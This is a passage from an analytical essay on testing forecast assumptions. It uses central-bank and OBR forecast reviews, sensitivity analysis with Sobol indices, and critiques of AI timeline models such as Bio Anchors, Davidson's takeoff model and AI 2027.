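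The CPB result is compatible with the original finding, which was strongest early in the crisis. Blanchard and Leigh suggested that the relationship later weakened partly because forecasters had learned from their errors and partly because multipliers had fallen. If forecasters did learn, finding the hidden assumption improved later forecasts. But lower multipliers would also have reduced the errors, so the weaker relationship alone can't show how much forecasters learned.

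Bank of England staff have since applied the same kind of test to the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the forecasts may have underestimated both how much higher wages raise prices two to three years later and how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce inflation. The Bank treats these results as leads to investigate, because they change with the period studied and could reflect some third factor.

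### The Bernanke review

In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0%, but a little over a year later it was 10.8%. After this error, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened to a similar degree and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

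Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank used its main forecast. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, yet the forecast assumed that rates would follow the path financial markets expected. If committee members thought the markets were wrong, the published forecast did not represent their view of the economy. Adjusting the forecast by judgement would hide the disagreement and mislead investors about which path the committee considered right. Bernanke advised the Bank to give this forecast less prominence and to warn readers clearly whenever the committee disagreed with the forecast's assumptions.

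The review also recommended regular alternative scenarios, which could show the effect of a different interest rate path, a jump in energy prices or a mistaken belief about how the economy works. Staff could use the same tools to work out how much of past errors came from inputs, judgements and other causes. This was difficult in 2024 because some of the Bank's software was out of date and staff did some steps by hand that should have been automatic.

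Some important assumptions were built into the Bank's main model, COMPASS. One was that people would always expect 2% inflation in the long run, so simulated inflation tended to return to the 2% target too quickly. Staff used their judgement to correct the results and started each forecast from the previous one. Bernanke warned that this practice could hide faults in the model and delay recognition of changes in the economy.

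The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations. By February 2025 it was using a new version of COMPASS with a better treatment of energy. It also stopped presenting the forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", and now calls it a baseline that a majority finds reasonable. In January 2026 it published its first evaluation under the new approach, along with the code.

That evaluation attributes about 4 points of the 8.2-point peak error in the August 2021 forecast to energy prices. Staff calculated this with the 2025 model, so the 4 points may include some of the 2021 model's errors, as in the example above. Higher export prices abroad explain nearly 1 point under the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff think they added another 2 points because companies passed on costs faster and more fully than usual, which is an error in the model.

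For forecasts two years ahead, however, wrong inputs explained little of the error in inflation, which since mid-2021 had been nearly 2 points higher than forecast on average. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in several of those forecasts, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Wrong inputs did explain most of the errors in GDP. The results therefore suggest that the Bank's equations for wages and prices most need work.

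In April 2026, with war in the Middle East making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had proposed. Its report contained three scenarios and no central forecast, as committee member Alan Taylor noted in *Central reservations* (2026). In the mildest scenario, energy prices followed futures markets, households cut spending by more than usual, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% (Reuters, 2026). The data released with the July *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) cover a central projection as well as scenarios, so the single forecast appears to have returned.

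It is too early to say whether any of this has made the forecasts more accurate. The January evaluation covers forecasts only up to August 2025, and three-year forecasts from that date will not be testable until 2028. Even then, a fair test would compare the Bank's forecasts with those made by other methods for the same period, so that the same shocks affect both. From 2015 to 2025, a simple model that used only past inflation had a typical error about 20% larger than the Bank's when forecasting one year ahead, but no larger when forecasting two or three years ahead. Some decisions are also still open. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to the review, report much discussion of whether the committee should publish the interest rate path it prefers.

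### An assumption that regular reviews did not fix

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official economic forecasts, has to assume how fast productivity will grow over the next five years. It publishes this assumption and reviews it at least once a year, but the assumption has repeatedly been too high.

Productivity has grown much more slowly since the 2008 financial crisis than it did before, and the OBR expected growth to recover. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* traces how the OBR lowered its forecast as growth stayed weak. The OBR made its largest cut in November 2017, when it lowered growth in the final year of the forecast by 0.6 percentage points and began to give more weight to the years since the crisis. It cut another 0.1 points in March 2020. In March 2025, the OBR reported that output per hour in 2024 had been 1.3% lower than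 it had forecast the previous autumn, according to City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves*.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), published in November, cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth by another 0.3 percentage points. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the new forecast has growth rising from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030. Even the reduced forecast therefore assumes that growth will pick up.

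This is a case of assumption drag despite regular review. Each review could lower the forecast a little but keep the assumption that growth would eventually recover, because a disappointing year could always mean that the recovery was late. Agreeing in advance on what would count as a sign of error might have prevented this. For example, the OBR could have committed to basing the forecast on the previous ten years after three consecutive shortfalls, unless it had new evidence of a recovery.

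Such a rule could also force a change at the wrong time. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* reported that, before the November revision, economists at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics called it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant. They pointed to payroll data that implied productivity growth of 2.1% in the year to mid-2025, and to the possible benefits of AI. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) presents alternative scenarios alongside the new forecast, which at least lets readers see how much depends on the productivity assumption.

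The Bank of England's unemployment forecasts have had a similar problem. A 2015 internal evaluation found that they were usually too high, and they were still too high on average over the following ten years.

### Rerunning AI forecasts

AI forecasters could adopt the central banks' method in four steps:

1. Publish a yearly path for every input, and name the source that will later supply the actual value.
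2. Keep a working copy of the model exactly as it was on the day of the forecast.
3. Rerun that copy every year with the actual inputs.
4. Report the error due to inputs separately from the remainder, and revise the model if the remainder keeps the same sign.

John Crox did something close to the third step when he put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model. For now, the method works best on quantities that forecasters can check every year, such as METR's time horizons.

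Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 had assumed that training compute would grow fourfold and algorithms would improve 3.4-fold each year. Using the link between compute and time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the forecaster would have predicted that horizons would double every seven months. If training compute actually grew fivefold, rerunning the forecast with that figure gives a doubling time of 6.5 months, but the actual doubling time is about 3.6 months. The wrong compute assumption explains only about 9% of the error on a logarithmic scale.

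The other 91% could be due to faster algorithmic progress or to a wrong equation. Algorithms would have had to improve about 32-fold a year to explain all of it. The rerun can't separate the two explanations if the forecaster calculates algorithmic progress as whatever compute doesn't explain, because the "actual" input would then always make the model fit perfectly. The forecaster needs a separate measurement, such as the result of training a model with new methods on the previous year's compute budget. AI companies could supply it. Without this measurement, a rerun of most AI forecasts would test little more than their assumptions about compute.

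If governments did limit training runs, forecasters could also use reruns to test forecasts that assumed no deliberate slowdown. If the model has an input for training run size, they can enter the limit and compare the new prediction with what happens.

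## Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast changes when its assumptions change. A forecaster can do it on the day of publication, whereas rerunning the model with actual inputs has to wait until those inputs are known. The forecaster can use it to find which assumption most deserves further research.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest method is to change one assumption, leave the others at their best-guess values and recalculate. In the Bio Anchors example, the wait is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by log₁₀ of the yearly growth factor, so there are only two numbers to change:

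| Gap | Wait at 3.6-fold yearly growth | Wait at 10.7-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 18.0 years | 9.7 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| 14 orders of magnitude | 25.2 years | 13.6 years |

Suppose the best guesses are a compute gap of 12 orders of magnitude and 3.6-fold annual growth. Increasing the gap from 10 to 14 multiplies the compute needed for human-level AI by 10,000 and lengthens the wait by 7.2 years. With the gap held at 12, raising annual growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold, only a threefold change, shortens the wait by 9.9 years.

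Growth has the larger effect because it compounds every year, while the requirement enters the calculation once. Without faster growth, the requirement would have to be about 330,000 times lower to shorten the wait to 11.7 years. An error that large in the average of the anchors was less likely than a threefold error in growth, although critics of Bio Anchors argued at length about its biological comparisons.

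The effect of a small change also depends on the starting point. Adding 0.1 to the growth factor shortens the wait by more than five months at 3.6-fold growth and by 17 days at 10.7-fold growth. A test near one best guess can therefore be a poor guide to how much an input matters elsewhere in its range.

Changing one assumption at a time also leaves out combinations. A forecaster who starts from the best guesses above would calculate the left-hand column and the middle row of the table, but not the wait of 9.7 years. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) shows how quickly this problem gets worse as a model gains inputs. It represents each possible combination of three inputs as a point in a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but no corner, so all the tested points lie within a sphere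 that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space of possible combinations.

None of this matters if the model is linear, meaning that a given change in one input has the same effect whatever its starting value and whatever the other inputs are. The arrival formula isn't linear, and neither are most AI forecasting models.

### Varying all the assumptions together

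Global methods change every input at once. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, borrow a comparison with a scaffold made of several connected stairs, which nobody would test by shaking one stair at a time. A typical global analysis has four steps:

1. Give each uncertain input a range, and decide how likely the values within it are.
2. Draw a value for every input at random and run the model.
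3. Repeat this thousands of times and calculate the variance of the results, a measure of how widely they spread.
4. Calculate how much of the variance is due to each input.

The usual measures for the last step are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Each input has two. The first is

first-order index of *x* = variance of E(*y* | *x*) ÷ variance of *y*

Here *y* is the forecast and E(*y* | *x*) is the average forecast over all the runs with a particular value of *x*. The first-order index is the fraction of the forecast's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of *x*. It is close to zero if E(*y* | *x*) hardly changes as *x* changes.

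The other measure is

total index of *x* = average of V(*y* | all inputs except *x*) ÷ variance of *y*

V(*y* | all inputs except *x*) is the variance that remains when every other input is fixed and only *x* varies. The total index is the fraction of the variance of *y* that would be left, on average, if the forecaster learned the value of every input except *x*. It includes interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If an input's total index is near zero, the forecaster can safely give it a single value. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify this, because the input might still matter in combination with others.

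In the arrival example, suppose that the number of orders of magnitude gained per year is equally likely to be anywhere between the values for 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. The indices then depend on the range for the gap:

| | Gap from 10 to 14 | Gap from 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, first-order index | 77% | 27% |
| Growth, total index | 78% | 29% |
| Gap, first-order index | 22% | 71% |
| Gap, total index | 23% | 73% |

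Growth matters over three times as much as the requirement with the narrower range, but less than the requirement with the wider one, even though the formula and the average gap are the same. In this example, growth matters more only if forecasters know the requirement to within a factor of about 5,000 in either direction. Cotra's separate anchors differed by far more than that, so her critics had some reason to concentrate on them.

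These indices assume that the inputs vary independently, but AI inputs are often correlated. An overestimate of compute growth often comes with an underestimate of algorithmic progress, so drawing the two rates independently would overstate the uncertainty about effective compute. Limits on the size of training runs would both slow compute growth and reduce the benefit of scale-dependent algorithms, so in that case independent draws would understate the uncertainty.

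### John Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model is a useful example of an interaction, because he reported the effects of his two main changes separately. He replaced the model's growth rates with figures based on Epoch's data, and he made a new estimate of what AI could already do.

Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Starting from the estimated size of the 2024 systems, Crox calculated that full automation would need 2 × 10³² operations with 2022 algorithms, compared with 10³⁶ in the original. The model then gave these dates for full automation:

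| | Original requirement | Requirement based on 2024 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| New growth rates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

(The date of 2043 that Alexander gives for the original model is Davidson's median, whereas 2040 is what the interactive version produced with its original settings. Crox's headline date of 2030 is later than the last cell because it is an average that includes a more conservative scenario.)

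Alone, the new growth rates bring the date forward by about five years, and the new requirement brings it forward by eight. Together, they bring it forward by about 11 years. This is less than the sum of 13 years, which would put the date at 2027, because each change shortens the wait that the other can reduce.

Crox attributed about half of the total change to the growth rates. That is true if the growth rates are changed first, because they then account for five of the 11 years, but they account for only three if the requirement is changed first. Averaging the two orders gives four years for the growth rates and seven for the requirement, so the requirement had the larger effect in this case.

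The interaction nearly disappears if the changes are measured as proportions. The simulation starts in 2022, so the original wait was 18 years. The new growth rates reduce it by about 28% and the new requirement by about 44%. Applying both reductions leaves about seven years, which gives 2029, close to the model's result. Forecasters who compare several changes to a model should therefore say whether they combine them by adding differences in years or by multiplying proportional changes in the wait.

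Crox puts the annual growth in effective compute at 2.5-fold in the original model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data, while Alexander's table lists 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold.

The lower figures differ because Crox took his from the settings of the interactive model. There, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of computing used for training grows 55%. Together, these make training compute grow 1.9-fold a year. Better algorithms raise the total to 2.3-fold, and population growth and slightly cheaper hardware account for the rest. Alexander's figure summarises both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, and implies that training compute would grow 2.8-fold.

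Crox and Alexander both use threefold algorithmic progress for the higher figures. Crox multiplies it by recent growth in training compute, which was at least fourfold. Alexander multiplies it by 3.6-fold compute growth, which also reflects what companies planned for the following years. Crox allowed for a slowdown too, but in separate scenarios outside the model.

Similar differences in annual growth change the wait much more when growth is slow. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 30.2 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, nearly nine years longer than at 3.6-fold. The wait at 12-fold growth is only half a year shorter than at 10.7-fold.

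### Why the Bio Anchors spreadsheet gave no warning

Cotra published her model with a spreadsheet and adjustable settings, so anyone could have entered faster algorithmic progress and seen the forecast date change. Astral Codex Ten credits her with doing a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit", since she also discussed which parameters mattered most. But readers have to decide which settings to change and by how much.

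The bio anchors model's own uncertainty was of little help. Its wide spread of dates came mostly from the compute requirement. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) criticised the model for using fixed values instead of distributions for variables such as algorithmic efficiency. An input with a fixed value has a Sobol index of zero, even if the value is badly wrong.

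Hobbhahn also reran the model with his own inputs. These are some of them:

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithmic efficiency to double | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Compute of human-level AI relative to the brain | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
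| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

He changed several inputs at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the 16-year difference between Cotra's median and his best guess is due to algorithms. His personal forecast at the time had a later median, 2041. He spread it more widely to account for uncertainty missing from the model, and included events the model left out, such as wars and pandemics. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too slow.

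Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified the growth rates as crucial if they had been distributions. The arrival example gives reason to doubt this. With compute growing 2.8-fold a year, Cotra's longest and shortest doubling times for algorithms give waits of 22.7 and 20.2 years. This 2.5-year difference is much smaller than the 7.2-year difference from changing the gap from 10 to 14. A formal analysis with her range would therefore have ranked algorithmic progress below the requirement.

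A sensitivity analysis would have revealed the problem only if its range had extended to threefold progress a year, or a doubling time of under eight months. Even Hobbhahn's aggressive version didn't go that far. His criticism was right, but replacing fixed values with distributions would have helped only if the distributions had also been wide enough, and there was very little evidence in 2020 to suggest how wide they should be.

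### Which inputs dominate other AI models

In Davidson's model, the compute required for full automation affects both the date and the speed of takeoff. Crox found that some other inputs mattered much less. Raising annual growth in chip spending from 19% to 40%, once investors recognise AI's potential, shortened takeoff by only about four months. Changing the shape of the curve linking effective compute to automation also had little effect on the date.

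Crox combined several favourable or unfavourable changes in his scenarios. If 2024 systems could already automate 10% of AI research tasks, the gap was smaller, and growth didn't slow, then full automation arrived by the end of 2026. With 1% automation, a larger gap and much slower growth, it arrived in the mid-2030s. Scenarios like these cover combinations of assumptions that one-at-a-time tests leave out, but they don't show how likely each combination is.

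Epoch's Direct Approach depends heavily on two inputs that nobody has measured. It assumes that AI can transform science once a human judge can't tell its scientific papers from those of real scientists. One input is how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one to identify the AI. The other is how long the text must be before it counts as indistinguishable. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports what happened when its authors changed them in Epoch's interactive model:

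| Inputs | Median arrival |
|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults, with judges needing 6.6 to 433 times as much text as an ideal judge | 2033 |
| Judges need 5 to 100 times as much | 2039 |
| Judges need 2 to 5 times as much | 2076 |
| The text must be ten times as long | 2057 |

The ranges for judges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Better judges are harder to fool, so the AI needs more compute. Changes in the opposite direction had much smaller effects, and no setting gave a median before 2025. The model assumes that no training run so far has produced transformative AI, which prevents the date from moving much earlier. A forecaster who tested only changes that favour earlier dates would have concluded that the two inputs had little effect.

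In *GATE*, Epoch's model of AI and the economy, the assumption about whether displaced workers move to other tasks or stay where they are matters more as AI automates more work. This choice changes the earlier limit on labour input by a factor of 2 when AI has automated half of all tasks, and by a factor of 100 when it has automated 99%.

This choice is a structural assumption, and a global analysis can include it as easily as a numerical one. The analyst draws one of the two options at random for each run. In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues recommended that analysts also treat scenarios as one more variable in a single analysis, instead of reporting separate results for each.

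The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model and reports that a few parameters matter much more than the rest. The five main sliders on the model's web page control the parameters with the largest effects on timelines and takeoff. Readers can also switch off some features to see their effect.

The time horizon chosen for automated coding shows how much one such input can matter. The estimate defended when the model came out was 130 years, while Kokotajlo's more recent estimate for a similar milestone was one year. The longer horizon requires seven more doublings, which would take 28 months at a constant doubling time of four months. Takeoff forecasts instead depend heavily on how fast AI's research judgement improves.

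The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland could be the basis for a better test. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, and they differed on several inputs. Replacing Lifland's values with Kokotajlo's one at a time, in different orders, would show which inputs account for most of the gap and how much of it depends on combinations of inputs. The model takes about a second to recalculate, so 10,000 runs would take less than three hours.

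### Assumptions and ranges that the analysis misses

Sensitivity analysis can vary only what is in the model. Bio Anchors, for example, did not model AI helping with AI research, so changing its settings would not have shown the effect of that help. An interactive version of a model may also not let users change some of the quantities in the model.

The Direct Approach relied on a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, which relates a model's performance to its size and amount of training data. In April 2024, Epoch's researchers reported that DeepMind's published constants didn't fit the data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into a related version of the Direct Approach, written as a Python notebook. The median forecast moved from 2054 to 2044, and the compute required fell by about two orders of magnitude. Users of the interactive model couldn't have found this effect,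 because it didn't let them change those constants.

The ranges chosen for the inputs can also be wrong. Saltelli and colleagues (2012) describe the computer model used to assess the safety of Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for radioactive waste in Nevada. It combined 286 smaller models, and one key input was how fast water would seep through the rock, which the analysts put at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the store, which meant some water had travelled about three metres a year, thousands of times faster than the top of the range.

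Critics cited by Saltelli and colleagues say the model treated the rock as uniform when water was probably flowing through cracks. This structural assumption made the range wrong, and testing more values within it would have made the result look more reliable than it was.

Past data can also produce ranges that are too narrow. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that depended on the chance of two borrowers defaulting together. They estimated this chance from a short period of rising house prices, so the formula made widespread defaults look very unlikely. Estimates of AI growth since 2020 similarly cover a single investment boom. A forecaster could extend the range to allow for a bust, or publish the indices for both a narrow and a wide range so readers can see whether the ranking changes.

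### The dispute over the Stern Review

Sensitivity analysis can do little to settle an argument when each side chooses its own tests, as happened in a public dispute over climate economics. The Stern Review, a 2006 report that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government, concluded that acting early on climate change would cost much less than the damage it prevented.

That conclusion depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future damage counts for less than present damage. $100 of damage a century from now counts as $25 today at a rate of 1.4% a year, but as $2 at 4%. The same damage two centuries from now counts as about $6 at the lower rate and 4 cents at the higher one, so the choice of rate matters more for damage further in the future.

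Stern's team and critics such as William Nordhaus exchanged rebuttals in which they changed one factor at a time. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres criticised both sides in "Sensitivity analysis didn't help". As Saltelli and colleagues summarise the critique, neither side had done a rigorous analysis with a proper statistical design. Both had also taken very uncertain numbers, including discount rates, at face value and applied them over two centuries, so they appeared to be using models to promote positions they already held.

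The discount rate is partly a moral judgement about how much future people's interests count. No research can discover its true value, so it makes little sense to calculate how much uncertainty would disappear if someone learned it. This is a good reason to keep the discount rate separate, but not a reason to test factual inputs, such as the damage from a given amount of warming, one at a time. An analyst can choose several discount rates and vary all the factual inputs together for each one.

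AI forecasters can likewise separate choices about what to forecast from uncertain facts. The definition of the milestone and the condition that nobody deliberately slows development are choices, while growth rates and compute requirements are uncertain facts. If forecasters drew all of them from ranges, the resulting date would have no clear meaning.

### How common the faults are

The Stern dispute wasn't unusual. Saltelli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 of the most cited papers on sensitivity analysis in 19 fields, published from 2012 to 2017. They judged that 42% didn't properly explore the combinations of inputs, a basic requirement. Of the 280 papers, 34% changed one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and the other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% had clearly linear models, for which changing one input at a time would have been enough.

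The review's evidence doesn't fully support its title, which describes many of these analyses as false. The reviewers checked the methods but didn't redo the calculations, and a poor method can still rank the inputs correctly, as it does in the arrival example with the narrower range. They also sampled highly cited papers, which they expected to be at least as rigorous as ordinary work in the same fields.

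Some analysts probably avoid global methods because they lack the statistical training. The economist Edward Leamer suggests that analysts also avoid them because the results can reveal an embarrassing amount of uncertainty. Varying every uncertain input may produce a range of answers so wide that the model no longer supports any conclusion, which tempts analysts to narrow the input ranges. Leamer would trust a conclusion only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful.

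The arrival example does not easily pass both parts of this test. With gaps of 10 to 14 orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year, a forecast made in 2020 gives dates from late 2029 to 2045. With the same growth rates and gaps of 6 to 18 orders of magnitude, which is closer to the real disagreement at the time, the range is late 2025 to 2052.

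## Adversarial audits of assumptions

In an adversarial assumption audit, someone other than the forecaster tries to find fault with a forecast by looking for its hidden or weak assumptions. Registers and sensitivity analyses cover only the assumptions and ranges that the forecaster thought of, and a hostile outsider may think of others.

Peer review and rival forecasts can also expose weak assumptions, but they have other purposes. Peer reviewers advise on whether work is good enough to publish and may never run its code. A rival forecaster offers a different date, which can rest on the same faulty assumption.

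AI 2027 had both outside reviewers and a rival forecast before anyone audited its timeline model. Its authors say that hundreds of people reviewed the scenario. According to Lifland, almost none of them looked at the separate write-up of the timeline model, and nobody raised the problems that a critic later found. The rival forecast, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, had a median date of 2033 for a superhuman coder, while the model's two main authors had medians of 2028 and 2030, according to the forum discussion *Comments on AI 2027*. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch roughly accepted the first step of the authors' preferred method but disagreed about how much work would remain after it. The forecasts could therefore differ by several years without anyone checking the equations.

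An audit may find errors, change the forecast, or make the forecast more accurate. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a forecaster can admit a mistake and keep the same date, or correct a mistake and end up with a less accurate forecast.

### How the AI 2027 timeline model worked

The model came out in April 2025 with its code, about 300 lines long. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each chose their own input values. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time horizons:

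1. Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Pick the shape of the trend at random. In Lifland's version, every doubling took equally long in 45% of simulations, each took 10% less time than the one before in another 45%, and growth slowed down in the rest.
3. Find when the horizon reaches the length needed for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put this at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years.
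4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, then shorten the wait to allow for AI's help with research.

The preferred method was more complicated. It started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research tasks. It then extended the time horizon trend for roughly 18 months and added about two years for difficulties that benchmarks leave out.

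### A curve that always reaches infinity

The write-up described the accelerating curve in words but gave no equation. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal worked out what the description implied.

Let *H*₀ be the starting horizon, *T*₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The times form a geometric series, so *n* doublings take

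*t* = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

Solving for the number of doublings completed by time *t* gives

*n* = ln(1 − α*t* ÷ *T*₀) ÷ ln(1 − α)

Each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, so *H* = *H*₀ × 2ⁿ, or

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t* ÷ *T*₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because 1 − α is less than 1. With the published values it is −6.58, and the horizon after *t* months is 15 minutes × (1 − *t* ÷ 45)^−6.58. As *t* approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. In general this happens at

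*t* = *T*₀ ÷ α

The starting horizon does not appear in that formula, and neither does the horizon needed for a superhuman coder. The following waits come from the published values, before any allowance for AI's help with research and with 2,000 working hours in a year:

| 80% horizon needed | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 29 months | 45 months |
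| 10 years (Lifland) | 37 months | 73 months |
| 1,000 years | 41 months | 103 months |
| 1 trillion years | 45 months | 238 months |

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with that horizon could do essentially nothing, yet the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the change delayed arrival in the simulations with constant or slowing growth. On the accelerating curve, cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays reaching Lifland's ten-year target by only eight months.

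(The peak came earlier than 45 months after publication because the simulations drew a range of doubling times and also sped up research. With a first doubling time of 2.5 months, the bottom of the authors' 80% range, the curve reaches infinity after 25 months.)

titotal also objected that the authors had given *H*₀ and α single values with no uncertainty. These omissions were not equally serious. Starting at 30 minutes instead of 15 brings Lifland's target forward by less than a month. Changing α has a much larger effect:

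| Reduction in each doubling time | Wait for a ten-year horizon | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland told Filan (2026), who hosts the podcast AXRP, that he chose the 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable". He had given it a range by June 2025, before the critique came out.

### Errors in the code and the charts

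titotal found a separate fault by running the model backwards. The model multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor representing AI's help, which started at about 1.1 and rose as AI approached a superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, the calculation made overall progress about 0.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That would mean AI had been slowing research down, and that progress had since become 66% faster. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022–2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

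The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between the starting factor and the final one, which was 8.5 in Lifland's version. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the excess over 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The model therefore overstated AI's help for most of the forecast period. Nobody could have found this mistake in a list of assumptions, because the authors intended both the starting and final values.

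Titotal also criticized a chart on the AI 2027 website that seemed to show the model's forecast but came from a separate, simplified calculation, in which each doubling was assumed to take 15% less time than the last. Two people associated with the project had posted versions of this chart with new METR results added, and had described the results as weak support for AI 2027.

The more complicated method had a similar problem. Its write-up presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. titotal at first called this part of the write-up a falsehood, believing it never mentioned the forecasters' dates, but apologised after learning that a table listed them. titotal had reduced the risk of such mistakes by sending the critique to Lifland for a factual check before publishing it.

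Even with correct code, METR's 11 data points could not determine the shape of the trend. titotal drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by giving a reason to ignore or emphasise certain points, and endorsed none of them:

| Assumption about the trend | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
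| The faster doubling of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up slowly, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at about ten hours | Never | Never |

### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project had offered a bounty for useful criticism, and it paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It published its full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. The group accepted that the code for AI's help was wrong, that it should have drawn the chart from the model, and that it had combined the parts of the complicated method badly. It also withdrew an argument for accelerating growth that relied on companies releasing models sooner after training, since this would make recent progress look faster than it was.

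Correcting the mistake in how the forecast modeled AI's help moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With the simpler method and Lifland's values, all the changes prompted by the two critics, plus a few small ones the authors made on their own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors had underestimated how much the errors mattered. In their first short reply in June, they doubted that the critique would move their median much.

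They maintained that their conclusion still held because a 30% chance made 2027 a serious possibility. This is true, but almost no audit would overturn such a modest conclusion. A 27-month delay mattered much more to anyone relying on the median date.

The authors also stood by faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more than 45% of the weight. One argument for it is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any length. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

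titotal had objected that an infinite horizon would mean doing a task that takes a person forever. The authors answered that it means only that the AI can do any task a person can finish, however long that takes. Their answer is convincing on the definition. But the argument says little about when the acceleration starts, since the horizon could grow at a constant rate for years and then shoot up. The authors accept that this is conceivable but don't expect such a sudden change.

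They also argue that doubling the horizon becomes easier as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many pieces of specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. Lifland tested the 10% figure by judging how hard different jumps seemed, then calculating what his answers implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks gave a 7% reduction per doubling. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years gave 30%. If his intuitions are right, the published curve was too steep for short tasks and too shallow for long ones.

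In the discussion after the first reply, titotal pointed out that near the end of the curve, with the published values, an AI's horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Training a new model takes longer than that, and the forecast accounted for AI's help with research separately. The forecasters can reply that closely related skills may improve together, but they have no measurements of horizons anywhere near that long.

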